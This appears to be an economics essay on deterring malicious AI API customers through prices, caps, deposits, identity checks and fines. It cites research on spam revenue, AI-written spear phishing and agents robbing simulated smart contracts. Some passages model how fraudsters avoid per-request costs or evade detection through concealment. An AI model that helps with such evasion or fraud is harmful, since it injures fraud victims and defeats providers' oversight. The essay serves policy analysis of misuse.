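Here *c* is the cost of serving a customer and E means the average over the buyers described. In words, wherever the cutoff is, the buyers above it must on average cost and harm at least as much as the product is worth to them. One cutoff isn't enough, because the provider can use a price to sell only to buyers above any cutoff it likes. If the product is worth more to some such group than the cost and harm of supplying them, selling to that group is better than a ban. (When customers buy varying amounts, the same condition applies with harm per unit and the value of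 the first unit.)

In the overlap example with keen malicious buyers, serving customers costs nothing. Access is worth 50,000 to the honest buyers and 1,400 to the malicious ones, or 51,400 in total. If each malicious buyer does 3,000 of harm, the total harm is 30,000, so the condition fails at a cutoff of zero and a ban is not the best policy. If each does 6,000, the total harm is 60,000 and the condition holds at zero. It also holds at higher cutoffs, so a ban is best. Buyers with valuations above 80 still do all 60,000 of the harm, but access is worth only 19,400 to them. Above 100, all the buyers are malicious, and each does 6,000 of harm but values access at no more than 200.

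If the malicious buyers' valuations instead match the honest buyers', 6,000 of harm each doesn't justify a ban. Free access would be worse than no access, because the harm of 60,000 exceeds the total value of 50,500. But buyers who value access above 80 have an average valuation of 90 and do an average of 59.41 of harm. The condition fails for them, and a price of 59.41 is better than a ban.

### When the provider knows only the average harm

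To use these results, a provider has to know how harm varies with valuation. Kang's 2026 paper assumes that the price-setter knows much less. He knows how valuations are distributed and the average harm per unit across buyers, but he doesn't know which buyers do the harm. He can use any price schedule, and he judges each one by the lowest welfare it could produce given what he knows. The best policy then depends on what he knows about selection:

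- If he knows nothing about selection, the best policy is a quantity ceiling, with units sold at cost below it.
- If he knows that selection is positive, so that keener buyers tend to do more harm, the best policy is the same ceiling.
- If he knows that selection is negative, the best policy is a uniform tax equal to average harm, with no ceiling.

When selection is unknown, the worst possibility is that the heaviest users do all the harm. Harm per buyer then equals average harm multiplied by the amount the heaviest users consume. A ceiling reduces that amount, but a surcharge below the ceiling makes other customers use less without reducing worst-case harm. Knowing that selection is positive doesn't change this, because the heaviest users could still do all the harm.

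Negative selection rules out that possibility. The worst remaining case is that harm is unrelated to valuation, so every level of use carries the same average harm. The provider can then do no better than charge everyone that average.

To see how much is at stake, take the three groups of users above and suppose that average harm across users is 5 dollars per million tokens. The table gives the total monthly cost per user, which is the value users lose by using less plus the harm they do. Each column uses a different assumption about who does the harm.

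| Policy | Tokens used (millions) by light, medium and heavy users | Heavy users do all the harm | Harm is spread evenly | Light users do all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at cost | 10, 20, 60 | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| Tax of 5 | 5, 15, 55 | 287.50 | 137.50 | 37.50 |
| Ceiling of 45 | 10, 20, 45 | 262.50 | 162.50 | 87.50 |

The best ceiling is 45 million tokens because, at that level, the value added by raising it would equal the harm added in the worst case. A heavy user would value another million tokens at 15 dollars more than they cost. Heavy users are a third of all users, so raising the ceiling by a million would create 5 dollars of value per user, averaged over all users. In the worst case, it would add the same amount of harm.

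The ceiling protects a provider against the case where heavy users do all the harm. It then saves 25 dollars per user compared with the tax, but it is worse than doing nothing if harm is spread evenly. Whether to choose it therefore depends on how likely harm is to be concentrated among heavy users, which worst-case reasoning leaves out. Kang defends focusing on the worst case by pointing to markets where a small minority accounts for much of the consumption, such as alcohol in the United States, where 8% of drinkers consume 51% of all alcoholic drinks.

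The policy is less abrupt if something is known about the most harm anyone could do. For goods that benefit others, Kang shows that when the upper and lower limits on the benefit are known, the schedule has two subsidy rates. The equivalent for a harmful good is a surcharge equal to the lowest possible harm up to some level of use, and to the highest possible harm above it. If the highest possible harm is far more than anyone would pay, the upper surcharge works as a ceiling on use.

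For a product that customers either have or don't have, such as access to one particular model, the ceiling has only two settings. The provider sells to nobody if average harm exceeds the average value of access above cost, and otherwise sells to everyone at cost. In the overlap example, average value is about 50. If each malicious buyer does 3,000 of harm, average harm is 29.70, so a provider that knew nothing about selection would give access away. If each does 6,000, average harm is 59.41, and the provider would sell to nobody, even if the valuations actually matched and a price of 59.41 would have been better.

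Knowing that selection is negative would help the provider a lot. If malicious valuations ran from 0 to 20, a provider that knew only the direction of selection and the average harm would charge 29.70. Welfare would be about 45,600, compared with 20,000 under free access and 48,000 at the best price. A provider that follows Kang's approach therefore needs evidence of negative selection before it relies on price.

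### What a ceiling would mean for an API

A ceiling on an API could be a usage cap (a maximum number of tokens per customer per month) or a capability cap (the strongest models are not for sale at any price). Governments already set usage caps for some dangerous goods. Kang's examples are laws that limit people to buying one gun a month, and a US law that limits purchases of pseudoephedrine, a medicine that can be made into methamphetamine. A usage limit is just another tier if customers can pay more to raise it or if large customers can negotiate it away.

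A cap hurts honest heavy users. In the example above, each heavy user, honest or not, loses $112.50 of value a month. The cap also has to apply per person rather than per account, since otherwise a customer with three accounts would have three times the limit.

The choice between the two kinds of cap depends on how harm grows with use. Kang's main results assume that harm is proportional to use, which is roughly right for spam. His 2024 paper extends the analysis to harm that grows faster than use, but not to harm that comes mostly from the first few units. Someone who wants a model's help with one dangerous step may need very few tokens, and a usage cap low enough to stop them would make the product useless to nearly everyone else. A capability cap could still work if the models on sale can't do that step, but it would also deny the stronger model to every honest customer who needs it.

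Diamond and Kang also count a malicious buyer's gain as a benefit to society. This makes little difference in the overlap example, because the malicious buyers gain at most 200 dollars and do thousands in harm. With theft, it can change the answer completely. If a fraudster takes 3,000 dollars from a victim and would have paid up to 3,000 for the tool he used, his gain cancels the victim's loss and the theft appears to do no net harm. A provider that doesn't want to count these gains can add each malicious buyer's valuation to the harm he does and use the same formulas. This adds the most harm for the malicious buyers who value access most, so it makes selection more positive and strengthens the case for a ceiling.

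### What a profit-seeking seller does instead

Kang also considers a regulator who gives extra weight to revenue, and finds that this changes how strict the best policy is but not what form it takes. That regulator still counts the harm, whereas a seller that cares only about profit and doesn't bear the harm ignores it.

In the overlap example, the seller keeps charging about 50 whether each malicious buyer does 3,000 of harm or 3 million. With matched valuations, the seller's price is too high if each malicious buyer does 3,000 of harm, because it turns away honest buyers the seller should serve, and too low if each does 6,000. If the malicious buyers are keen and do 6,000 of harm each, society would be better off without the product, but the seller still makes money from it.

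The seller's incentives differ more from society's when it decides whether to look for malicious customers. At a price of 50, ten keen malicious buyers bring in 500 of revenue and do 30,000 of harm. Removing them would be worth almost 30,000 to society, even after subtracting the gains they would lose. The seller would lose 500, plus the cost of finding them. It has a financial reason to act only if the misuse would otherwise cost it at least that much, for example through fines, lost customers or staff who leave.

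Customers can supply part of the missing incentive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that sells to competing businesses. When the AI makes an error, such as giving unqualified legal advice, the businesses bear the losses and the provider faces no liability or reputational damage. The provider still invests in safety because businesses will pay more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. A provider has even less reason to invest in preventing deliberate misuse, because a customer who wants to commit fraud won't pay extra for a model that refuses to help.

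### Paying a seller not to sell

The people who would be harmed by a sale could in principle pay the seller to refuse it. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) begins with Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Several countries wanted to buy weapons or nuclear material. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared Ukraine would sell them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt.

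In their model, a seller has one item, and whoever buys it may harm the other potential buyers. Suppose a criminal group would pay 200 for a hacking tool that nobody else wants, and would use it against two banks, costing each 3,000. The seller announces that it will sell to the group unless each bank pays slightly less than 3,000. Each bank knows its own refusal would trigger the sale, so both pay. The seller collects almost 6,000 and keeps the tool.

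Suppose everyone knows what the item is worth to each buyer and how much harm each would do. The seller sells only if the item is worth at least as much to the buyer as the total harm to everyone else. Otherwise it keeps the item and charges each potential victim the most that he could lose from a sale. Jehiel and colleagues prove that no other selling procedure would earn more. A seller that cares only about money therefore makes the same decision as one that cares about welfare, because it would give up the victims' payments if it sold.

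The result is weaker when only the buyer knows how much harm he would do. Jehiel and colleagues consider two potential buyers whose valuations and harms are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller can't distinguish buyers by harm, so it uses the average harm of 0.5 for both. It sells to the buyer with the higher valuation if that valuation is above 0.75, whereas the threshold would be 0.5 for a harmless item. The seller may therefore sell to someone who values the item at 0.8 and would do 0.95 of harm with it. The seller earns 1.11 on average, more than double the 0.42 it would earn from a harmless item.

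The scheme depends on threats that the seller may not want to carry out. If one bank refuses to pay, the seller would do better to take 3,000 from the other bank than to sell the tool for 200. A bank that expects this will refuse and let the other one pay. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit to carrying out its threats, and they expect outcomes to be further from the social optimum when it can't.

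Most victims of AI misuse could not take part in such a scheme. People don't know in advance that they will be defrauded, and the seller doesn't know whom to ask for money. If 30,000 dollars of expected harm is spread over a million people, each person's expected loss is three cents, which is less than it would cost to collect the payment. The seller also could not plausibly threaten to make a dangerous sale because one person in a million had refused to pay. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) makes the general point that solutions that rely on bargaining among the affected parties require that bargaining to be frictionless.

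A government could pay the seller on everyone's behalf not to sell, as the United States did with Ukraine. But Jehiel and colleagues consider a seller with only one item, and Ukraine could destroy its missiles. An AI provider can sell access to the same model any number of times, and other companies sell similar models. A government would have to pay every company able to make the dangerous sale, which would give new companies a reason to develop something dangerous so they could be paid to withhold it.

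## Theory: deposits, verification and penalties as part of the contract

A penalty can make honest and malicious buyers with the same valuation choose differently, because the malicious buyer is more likely to incur it. A seller can write the penalty into the contract or add other terms that burden a malicious buyer more than an honest one.

### A second term in insurance contracts

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) explained how a second contract term can sort customers. Its customers differ only in how likely they are to have an accident, which each customer knows and insurers don't. If insurers set only a price per dollar of cover, everyone buys at the lowest price. So insurers fix the amount of cover too. One policy gives full cover at a high price per dollar, and another gives partial cover at a low price. Low-risk customers accept partial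 cover because they will probably never claim, while high-risk customers pay more for full cover.

Suppose each customer has $100 and would lose $64 in an accident, which happens to half of the high-risk customers and a tenth of the low-risk ones. Customers dislike risk, so the value of money to them is its square root. Competing insurers charge high-risk customers $32 for full cover. Low-risk customers pay 10 cents per dollar of cover, but insurers can't sell them more than about $7.40 of cover, because high-risk customers would then prefer the cheaper policy. Low-risk customers therefore go almost uninsured, although full cover at the low-risk rate would cost only $6.40. High-risk customers gain nothing from this, since they would pay the same if there were no low-risk customers.

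In this example, low-risk customers would prefer to share a policy with high-risk ones if fewer than about 6% of customers were high-risk, since the shared price would be only slightly above their own. A company could profit from offering such a policy, so the separate ones wouldn't last. The shared policy can't last either, because a rival could attract just the low-risk customers with a little less cover at a lower price. Rothschild and Stiglitz conclude that the market may have no equilibrium.

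Honest AI customers have even less reason to accept burdensome terms. Malicious customers are probably well under 6% of the total, and most of the harm they do falls on outsiders, so it doesn't raise honest customers' bills. If only one company imposed such terms, it might lose honest customers to its rivals, so the terms have to put little burden on honest customers.

Rothschild and Stiglitz also assume that each customer can buy only one policy, which they admit is objectionable. A high-risk customer who could secretly buy several small policies would get full cover at the low-risk price. When Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko allowed undisclosed extra policies in the model, the separate contracts disappeared. Everyone bought the same policy, and high-risk customers bought extra cover at a price that reflected their own risk. Extra accounts get around a usage cap in the same way, but a deposit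 is harder to get around because each account needs its own.

### Waiting, identity checks and logs

Governments face a similar problem when people who don't need aid can pose as people who do. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, proposed that programmes could use "ordeals", meaning pure burdens that applicants must bear to qualify. If one applicant would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a payment and another would gain 10, an ordeal that reduces wellbeing by 11 units would deter only the second. Eyal and Herlitz give waiting times, travel and form-filling in healthcare as examples.

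An ordeal that is equally burdensome for everyone sorts people exactly as a price does. If access is worth 500 to a malicious buyer and 50 to an honest one, an ordeal as burdensome as paying 60 keeps out only the honest one. An ordeal is also more wasteful than a price, because nobody receives a payment. Nichols and Zeckhauser therefore require that a restriction burden impostors much more than it burdens the people the programme is for.

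They show that a mild restriction can do this. Suppose low-wage workers receive a payment on condition that they earn slightly less than they would choose to. They lose almost nothing, because they are still close to their best choice. A high-wage worker posing as one of them is already earning far less than he would like, so each further cut hurts him more. In the paper's numerical example, this limit lets the government raise the payment from 1.25 to 1.575 without attracting impostors, and the low-wage worker ends up better off despite the limit. An AI provider could similarly let customers use a security tool only on systems whose owners have confirmed their permission. Most honest testers have that permission anyway, and an intruder can't easily get it.

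A waiting period is less well targeted. Suppose a new account gets full access only after a week. A hobbyist hardly minds, a company with a deadline may mind a lot, and someone who has planned a fraud for months can easily wait. The wait becomes more selective if the provider also closes accounts when it detects misuse. An honest customer who stays for two years then spends about 1% of that time waiting, while a fraudster whose accounts are each closed after a week of full access spends half his time waiting. He can avoid this by opening accounts in advance, so the provider also has to make it hard for one person to open many.

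An identity form takes honest and malicious customers the same twenty minutes to fill in. But it also exposes the malicious customer to punishment, because the provider can then ban him under his real name, and victims or prosecutors can find him. He can use someone else's identity instead, so the burden on him is the smaller of the expected punishment under his own name and the price of a borrowed identity. Identity checks also burden some honest customers, such as people without the right documents or journalists who want to hide what they are investigating.

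Logging is a burden for honest customers with confidential work, such as law firms and hospitals. It is a greater burden for malicious customers only if someone examines the logs and can act on them. Logs make detection more likely and identity verification increases the penalty after detection, so each is much less useful without the other.

### When a deposit separates buyers

A deposit lets the provider hold the penalty money before any misuse occurs. Suppose each customer pays a deposit *D*, which the provider returns at the end of the month unless it flags the customer for misuse. It flags an honest customer with probability *f* and a malicious one with probability *d*. After paying the ordinary price, an honest customer gains *v*ₕ from a month's access and a malicious customer gains *v*ₘ.

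- The honest buyer buys if *v*ₕ − *fD* ≥ 0, so the deposit can be at most *v*ₕ/*f*.
- The malicious buyer stays out if *v*ₘ − *dD* < 0, so the deposit must be more than *v*ₘ/*d*.

A deposit can satisfy both conditions only if *v*ₘ/*d* is less than *v*ₕ/*f*, which means

*v*ₘ/*v*ₕ < *d*/*f*

A malicious buyer may gain more from access than an honest one, but screening works only if the ratio of their gains, malicious to honest, is smaller than the same ratio of their chances of being flagged.

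In an illustrative example, the provider flags 0.1% of honest customers and 30% of malicious ones each month, so *d*/*f* is 300. Access is worth $50 to an honest buyer.

| Malicious buyer's gain | Deposit must exceed | Most an honest buyer would post | Honest buyer's expected loss at the lowest deposit that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 167 | 50,000 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 1,667 | 50,000 | 1.67 |
| 5,000 | 16,667 | 50,000 | 16.67 |
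| 50,000 | 166,667 | 50,000 | no deposit works |

In the top row, the two buyers gain the same amount, so no price could separate them. A deposit of $167 keeps the malicious buyer out and costs the honest one 17 cents on average. A deposit also works if the malicious buyer gains ten or a hundred times as much as the honest one. If he gains a thousand times as much, any deposit large enough to deter him would also deter the honest buyer.

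These figures leave out the cost of tying up money, which can matter more than false flags. If tying up the money costs every buyer 0.5% of the deposit a month, an honest buyer's expected cost rises from 0.1% of the deposit to 0.6%, while a malicious buyer's rises from 30% to 30.5%. The honest buyer would then post at most about 8,300 dollars, and no deposit within that limit could deter a malicious buyer who gains more than about 2,540 dollars. The provider can reduce this cost by paying interest on deposits.

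Banks use collateral similarly, because a safe borrower is less likely to lose it. In a laboratory experiment, Capra et al., in *Moral hazard and credit screening*, found that menus combining collateral with interest rates separated borrowers by risk. Besanko and Thakor (1987), in *Collateral and Rationing*, find that collateral helps competing banks sort borrowers but that a monopoly bank never uses it. If the same is true of AI, a provider with no close rivals may have no commercial reason to ask for deposits.

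### Contracts that use a later signal

A flag is a signal that arrives after the sale and is related to what the customer knew beforehand. *Optimal contracts with public ex post information* (Riordan and Sappington, 1988) studies a buyer who hires a supplier without knowing the supplier's costs and later sees public information related to them. Under some conditions, the buyer does as well as if he had known the costs from the start. One sufficient condition, roughly, is that the signal has at least as many possible values as there are types of supplier. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) shows something similar for auctions in which bidders know something about each other. The seller can earn as much as if it knew what everyone was willing to pay, provided it can construct suitable lotteries.

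*On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design* (Danau and Vinella, 2016) explains how these lotteries work when the signal comes from outside. The contract attaches a reward to one value of the signal and a punishment to the others. These average to zero for someone who chooses the contract meant for his type, but someone of another type who chooses it faces different odds and loses on average.

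An AI provider could do this by adding a small bonus to the deposit. Suppose it pays $1.70 a month to each customer it doesn't flag and takes $1,700 from each customer it flags. An honest customer gets the bonus in 999 months out of 1,000 and loses the deposit in the other, so he breaks even. A malicious customer loses about $509 a month on average, which is more than the $500 he gains from access.

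The bonus removes the limit on *v*ₘ/*v*ₕ, because a larger deposit no longer costs honest customers anything on average. With a deposit of about 167,100 dollars and a bonus of 167, the provider could deter even the malicious buyer who gains 50,000. In principle, any difference between *d* and *f* is enough to deter malicious buyers. In practice, an honest customer would have to deposit about 167,100 dollars for access that is worth 50 to him. The provider would also have to pay the bonus only to customers who actually use the service, or people would open idle accounts to collect it.

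Danau and Vinella call such large punishments a serious drawback and study what happens when there is a limit on how much anyone can lose. The ideal outcome is then possible only if the limit is high enough. In *Optimal Contracting in Agency with Verifiable Ex Post Information*, Kessler, Lülfesmann and Schmitz find that with limited losses, an additional signal can even reduce the two sides' combined gains.

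*On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that full extraction also requires that people's beliefs about the signal reveal their preferences. Two fraudsters might both expect the provider to flag them with probability 30%, although access is worth 500 to one and 5,000 to the other. Every lottery then has the same expected value for both, so a provider that wants to deter both has to set the deposit high enough for the one who gains more.

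### Objections to deposits

Many honest buyers, such as students and small companies in poor countries, could not raise 1,700 dollars. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analyses rules that let people take part in a risky activity only if they own enough to pay for some of the harm they might do. These rules exclude people who would take too little care because they have little to lose, but they also exclude some poor people whose gain from the activity is larger than the expected harm. Shavell shows that, because of this second effect, the best requirement is always lower than the harm itself, and that having a requirement is worthwhile only if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care.

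Insurance is the usual alternative. In Shavell's example, someone with $100,000 has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, his expected liability is $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of insurance, he pays a premium of $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. But insurance improves his behaviour only if the insurer can observe how careful he is.

A company that posted deposits for AI customers would have the same difficulty. Suppose 1% of customers are malicious and the company can't identify them. It would lose an average of 6.78 dollars per customer on a deposit of 1,700, so it could charge everyone about 7 dollars. A malicious buyer would pay 7 dollars for access worth 500, so the deposit would no longer deter him. The company would have to check its customers or recover the money from those the provider flags. An employer or a university that posts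 a deposit for its own staff could do both more easily.

Another objection is that customers may be risk-averse. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof by Robert that the Cremer-McLean result fails if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability. Risk aversion is a minor problem when the deposit is small relative to a customer's savings. Under logarithmic utility, a standard way to model dislike of risk, someone with 5,000 dollars would pay about 2.10 to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing a 1,700-dollar deposit, which is an average loss of 1.70. If the deposit were 4,900 dollars, he would pay nearly 20 to avoid an average loss of 4.90. Distrust may matter more, because a customer who believes the provider flags 5% of honest users expects to lose 85 dollars on a 1,700-dollar deposit and won't buy access worth 50. The provider could reassure him by publishing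 its error rate and letting customers appeal.

A fraudster may also pay the deposit with stolen money. Suppose he could sell a stolen dollar for only 5 cents. Losing the deposit then hurts him one twentieth as much as losing his own money would, and the highest ratio of gains at which a deposit works falls from 300 to 15. To deter someone who gains 500 dollars, the provider would need a deposit of more than 33,333 dollars, up from 1,667. The provider could instead accept only payments that it can trace to the customer's own bank account, and give access only after the time for disputing the payment has passed. But tracing the payment requires identity verification, and borrowed identities can defeat that too.

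Some harms are too large for any deposit to cover. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with 30,000 dollars treats a liability of 100,000 exactly like one of 30,000, because he can't pay more than he has. A fine for causing a disaster therefore deters very few people. But a deposit only has to exceed *v*ₘ/*d* to deter an attacker, whatever the harm, and a buyer who can't raise the money can't get access at all. So a deposit can stop a poor attacker who would do enormous damage, but not one who has the money, or a rich backer, and wants the damage enough to lose the deposit. The threat of prison may deter that buyer, but only if the authorities can identify and reach him. Otherwise the provider has to check customers before selling them the capability, or not sell it.

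A provider that keeps forfeited deposits has an incentive to flag honest customers. With 10,000 honest customers and a deposit of $1,700, raising the false-flag rate from 0.1% to 0.2% brings in another $17,000 a month. The provider also has a reason not to deter malicious customers. If the deposit is $1,660, a malicious customer who gains $500 a month still signs up, and the provider collects an average of $498 a month from him. If the deposit is $1,670, he stays away and the provider collects nothing. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* describes the same problem with private law enforcers who earn money for each offence they detect. They may not monitor closely, because strong deterrence reduces their revenue.

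Forfeited deposits could go to victims or a charity, and an outside body could decide disputed cases. The provider would then have no reason to flag honest customers, but it would also have little reason to pay for investigations. It could make private deals with flagged customers, for example by withdrawing a flag in return for half the deposit, which would leave both better off. The outside body would therefore have to see every flag as it is raised, and would probably have to require the provider to look for misuse.

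Finally, misuse may look like honest work, since a security tester and an intruder looking for the same flaw may send nearly identical requests. If the provider flags each of them 1% of the time, a $1,700 deposit costs each of them $17 on average and works only as a price. If it flags 2% of intruders and 1% of testers, a plain deposit can deter intruders without driving away testers only if the intruders gain less than twice as much as the testers do. The provider can look for evidence beyond the requests themselves, such as who owns the system or whether a victim complains later. Complaints can take months to arrive, so the provider would have to hold deposits for longer, which costs honest customers more in interest.

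### Fining users or regulating the product

A regulator can also fine people whose carelessness lets others do harm. Chattopadhyay, Feamster and colleagues (2019), in *Selling a Single Item with Negative Externalities*, study internet-connected devices such as cameras, which attackers have taken over and used to knock websites offline. Neither the owner nor the manufacturer suffers from these attacks. A regulator can require the manufacturer to spend an amount *c* on the security of each device, or fine the owner an amount *y* if someone hacks it. The owner can also spend effort worth *x* on security, for instance by choosing a strong password. The chance that someone hacks the device is

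e^(−(*c* + *kx*))

where *k* is how much a dollar of the owner's effort adds to security, compared with a dollar of the manufacturer's. The regulator wants as few of the devices sold as possible to be hacked, while leaving the seller a minimum profit.

If all owners have the same *k*, the regulator needs only one of the two policies. Suppose it wants a total level of security *S*. Requiring this from the manufacturer costs *S* per device. To get it from an owner, the regulator has to set a fine of e^*S*/*k*. The owner then spends *S*/*k* on effort. His device still gets hacked with probability e^(−*S*), so he also pays 1/*k* in fines on average. His total cost is (*S* + 1)/*k*, so the fine costs less than the requirement only if *k* is greater than 1 + 1/*S*.

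Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that the cutoff is 1 + 1/*c*\*, where *c*\* is the most that security can cost per device before the seller's profit falls below the minimum. If *c*\* is 2, fines are better only when owners are at least 1.5 times as effective as the manufacturer. A slight advantage isn't enough, because even careful owners pay fines when they are unlucky.

If owners differ but are all below the cutoff, regulating the product is best. If they are all above it, fining owners does better than any policy under which the seller charges its most profitable price. A mixed population may need both policies. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show a loose guarantee that a single policy can always keep at least an eighth of the profit with at most 40/3 times the share of hacked devices.

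Fines also affect who buys. In one example, half the potential buyers can do nothing to protect a device, and the fine keeps them from buying. If the other half are ten times as effective as the manufacturer at protecting devices, attackers hack 3.7% of the devices sold. If the first half then become as effective as the manufacturer, they start to buy, and the share of hacked devices rises to 20%, although nobody has become more careless.

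When the harm is intentional, a fine can still help mainly through this effect on who buys, because a malicious AI customer won't spend effort preventing harm he wants to do. He resembles an owner with *k* = 0, who buys if the product is worth more to him than its price plus the expected fine. This is the same as the deposit condition. Product regulation also carries over in part, because safeguards built into a model apply to every customer, including those who don't expect to pay a fine.

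A malicious customer may, however, spend effort on avoiding detection. Suppose concealment works in the same way as care does in the model, so that spending *x* dollars on it reduces his chance of being flagged from *d* to *d*e^(−*kx*). Faced with a large enough deposit *D*, he spends the amount that minimises his total cost, which is then

(ln(*kdD*) + 1)/*k*

With concealment, the malicious customer's expected loss grows only with the logarithm of the deposit, rather than in proportion to it. Under the earlier figures, if each 100 dollars he spends on concealment cuts his chance of being flagged by 63% (*k* = 0.01), his expected loss from a 1,700-dollar deposit is only 263 dollars. That no longer deters someone who gains 500 dollars, so the provider would need a deposit of about 18,200 dollars. At 50,000 dollars, the most an honest customer would post, the malicious customer's expected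 loss is about 600 dollars, compared with 15,000 dollars without concealment.

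## Measured gains: what malicious buyers can afford to pay

A price or deposit deters a malicious buyer only if it exceeds what access is worth to him. Researchers have estimated what several kinds of misuse earn, either by observing criminals or by staging attacks themselves, but nobody has surveyed malicious buyers about what access is worth to them. In these estimates, a spam email earned its sender a few millionths of a dollar, while the largest of the simulated thefts described below took $3.5 million.

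A criminal would pay less for access to an AI model than his crimes bring in. Herley points out in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that the average gain from an attack, counting the failures, has to exceed the average cost. That cost includes finding victims and turning stolen access into money, which is often the hardest part. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers they discover, for example, so stolen bank passwords sell for a tiny fraction of what is in the accounts. The most a criminal would pay for the model is what remains of his takings after his other costs, minus what he could have earned without it.

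### Bulk spam

To measure what spam earns, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008, *Spamalytics*) infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent it. They changed the links in some emails so that recipients reached harmless copies of the spammers' websites. One campaign advertised an online pharmacy in about 350 million emails over 26 days. Only 28 recipients tried to buy anything, and their orders came to $2,732, or $7.86 per million emails. The pharmacy probably kept about half of that, which left the spammer roughly $4 per million.

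A charge of $4 per million emails would therefore have taken everything the spammer earned, and honest senders would hardly have noticed it. Criminals who hired someone else to deliver their spam paid around $80 per million emails. Legitimate commercial mailers charged honest businesses about ten times as much, some 200 times what Storm's operators earned from the same number of emails.

The estimate rests on so few sales that, with an average of 28, chance alone could easily produce 19 or 40. The researchers counted visits to the purchase page as sales because their copy of the site took no payments. They also warn against applying the rate to other campaigns. But the estimate would have to be 200 times too low before spammers could afford what honest mailers paid.

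At current prices, AI is already too expensive for a spammer who wants a new text for every recipient. A 200-token email costs a hundredth of a cent to write on Haiku 5.5, or $100 per million emails, and he would need about 26 times as many sales to cover that. But he can avoid the cost by having the model write one email and sending it to everybody, so the provider sees only one cheap request. Even a $200 monthly fee wouldn't stop him, since Kanich and colleagues estimate that Storm's whole pharmacy campaign brought in about $7,000 a day.

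The harm from spam also far exceeds the revenue. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) uses infiltration studies to estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year worldwide. It puts the cost to American firms and consumers alone at almost $20 billion. Spammers and merchants therefore earn at most about one cent per dollar of harm, so a charge of slightly over 1% of the harm would make the business unprofitable if someone could collect it on every message.

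Other attacks are already unprofitable because each victim takes some effort. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of someone's dog. This may work occasionally, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs much more than the information is worth. AI can do that sort of research cheaply, so it could make some of these attacks profitable.

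### Emails written for one person

Spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a deceptive email to one person, used to take too much work to do on a large scale. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that an attacker who spends effort on each victim needs a few victims with very valuable accounts and a way to identify them.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment on 101 volunteers. An AI tool researched each person in one group and wrote them an email without human help, and 54% clicked the link. The click rate was also 54% for emails by human experts, and 12% for ordinary spam. Researching and writing an email by hand took 34 minutes, while the AI tool did it for about four cents.

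The experiment stopped at the click, so the researchers had to assume what a click is worth. They took $136 per successful fraud from industry estimates. For the share of clicks that lead to a payment, they used rates from legitimate marketing, which run from 0.6% to 7.9% with a median of 2.35%. They also allowed one cent for sending each email and a minute of the fraudster's time, worth about nine cents at Russian wages. On those figures, AI prices could rise a long way before the fraud stopped paying:

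| Share of clicks that pay | Expected takings per email | Most he could pay for AI per email | As a multiple of the actual AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $0.44 | $0.34 | 8 |
| 2.35% | $1.72 | $1.62 | 40 |
| 7.9% | $5.78 | $5.68 | 142 |

These figures are probably overestimates, because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money and the cost of building the tool, which the researchers put at $16,120. At the middle rate, a fraudster would have to email about 10,200 people to recover that cost. The AI bill for those emails would be about $410, so token prices would hardly affect his decision to start. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) put the cost of generating a targeted email at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. That is at least 500 times what Storm earned per message, but still a small fraction of the takings in the table.

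An honest salesperson who made $136 on each sale, and whose emails did equally well, would value the tool as much as the fraudster does. This is partly because the conversion rates used for the fraudster come from honest marketing. Until someone measures how often a click leads to a theft, the best guess is that honest and malicious users' valuations overlap heavily for this kind of work, as in the matched case.

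A price per token can still affect how many people a fraudster attacks. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues describe the value of an attack as the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. They tested AI models on half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords for $1.50. An AI model found more than 600, with fewer false alarms, for between $60 and $100. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the extra cost pays off if a password is worth more than 40 cents.

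The AI search cost 40 to 67 cents per employee. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* reports that criminals have sold access to infected computers for only 10 to 18 cents each, so searching every one of them with AI would not have been worth the cost at 2025 AI prices. Each time AI prices fell, more of the computers would become worth searching. A provider that cuts its prices may therefore see more misuse from its existing malicious customers, even if it attracts no new ones.

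### Theft and break-ins

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain without human involvement. A flaw in one can let a thief take the money directly, so researchers can measure what an attack would yield by running it on a copy of the blockchain. In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic's fellowship programme, reported a search of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 found two it could rob and took a total of $3,694 in the simulation. The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which would have left a profit of $218.

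A 7% price rise would have wiped out that profit. But most of the cost came from contracts where the agent found nothing, so an attacker who could rule out half of them in advance would roughly halve their costs. The median number of tokens needed for a successful attack also fell by 70% over four generations of Anthropic's models.

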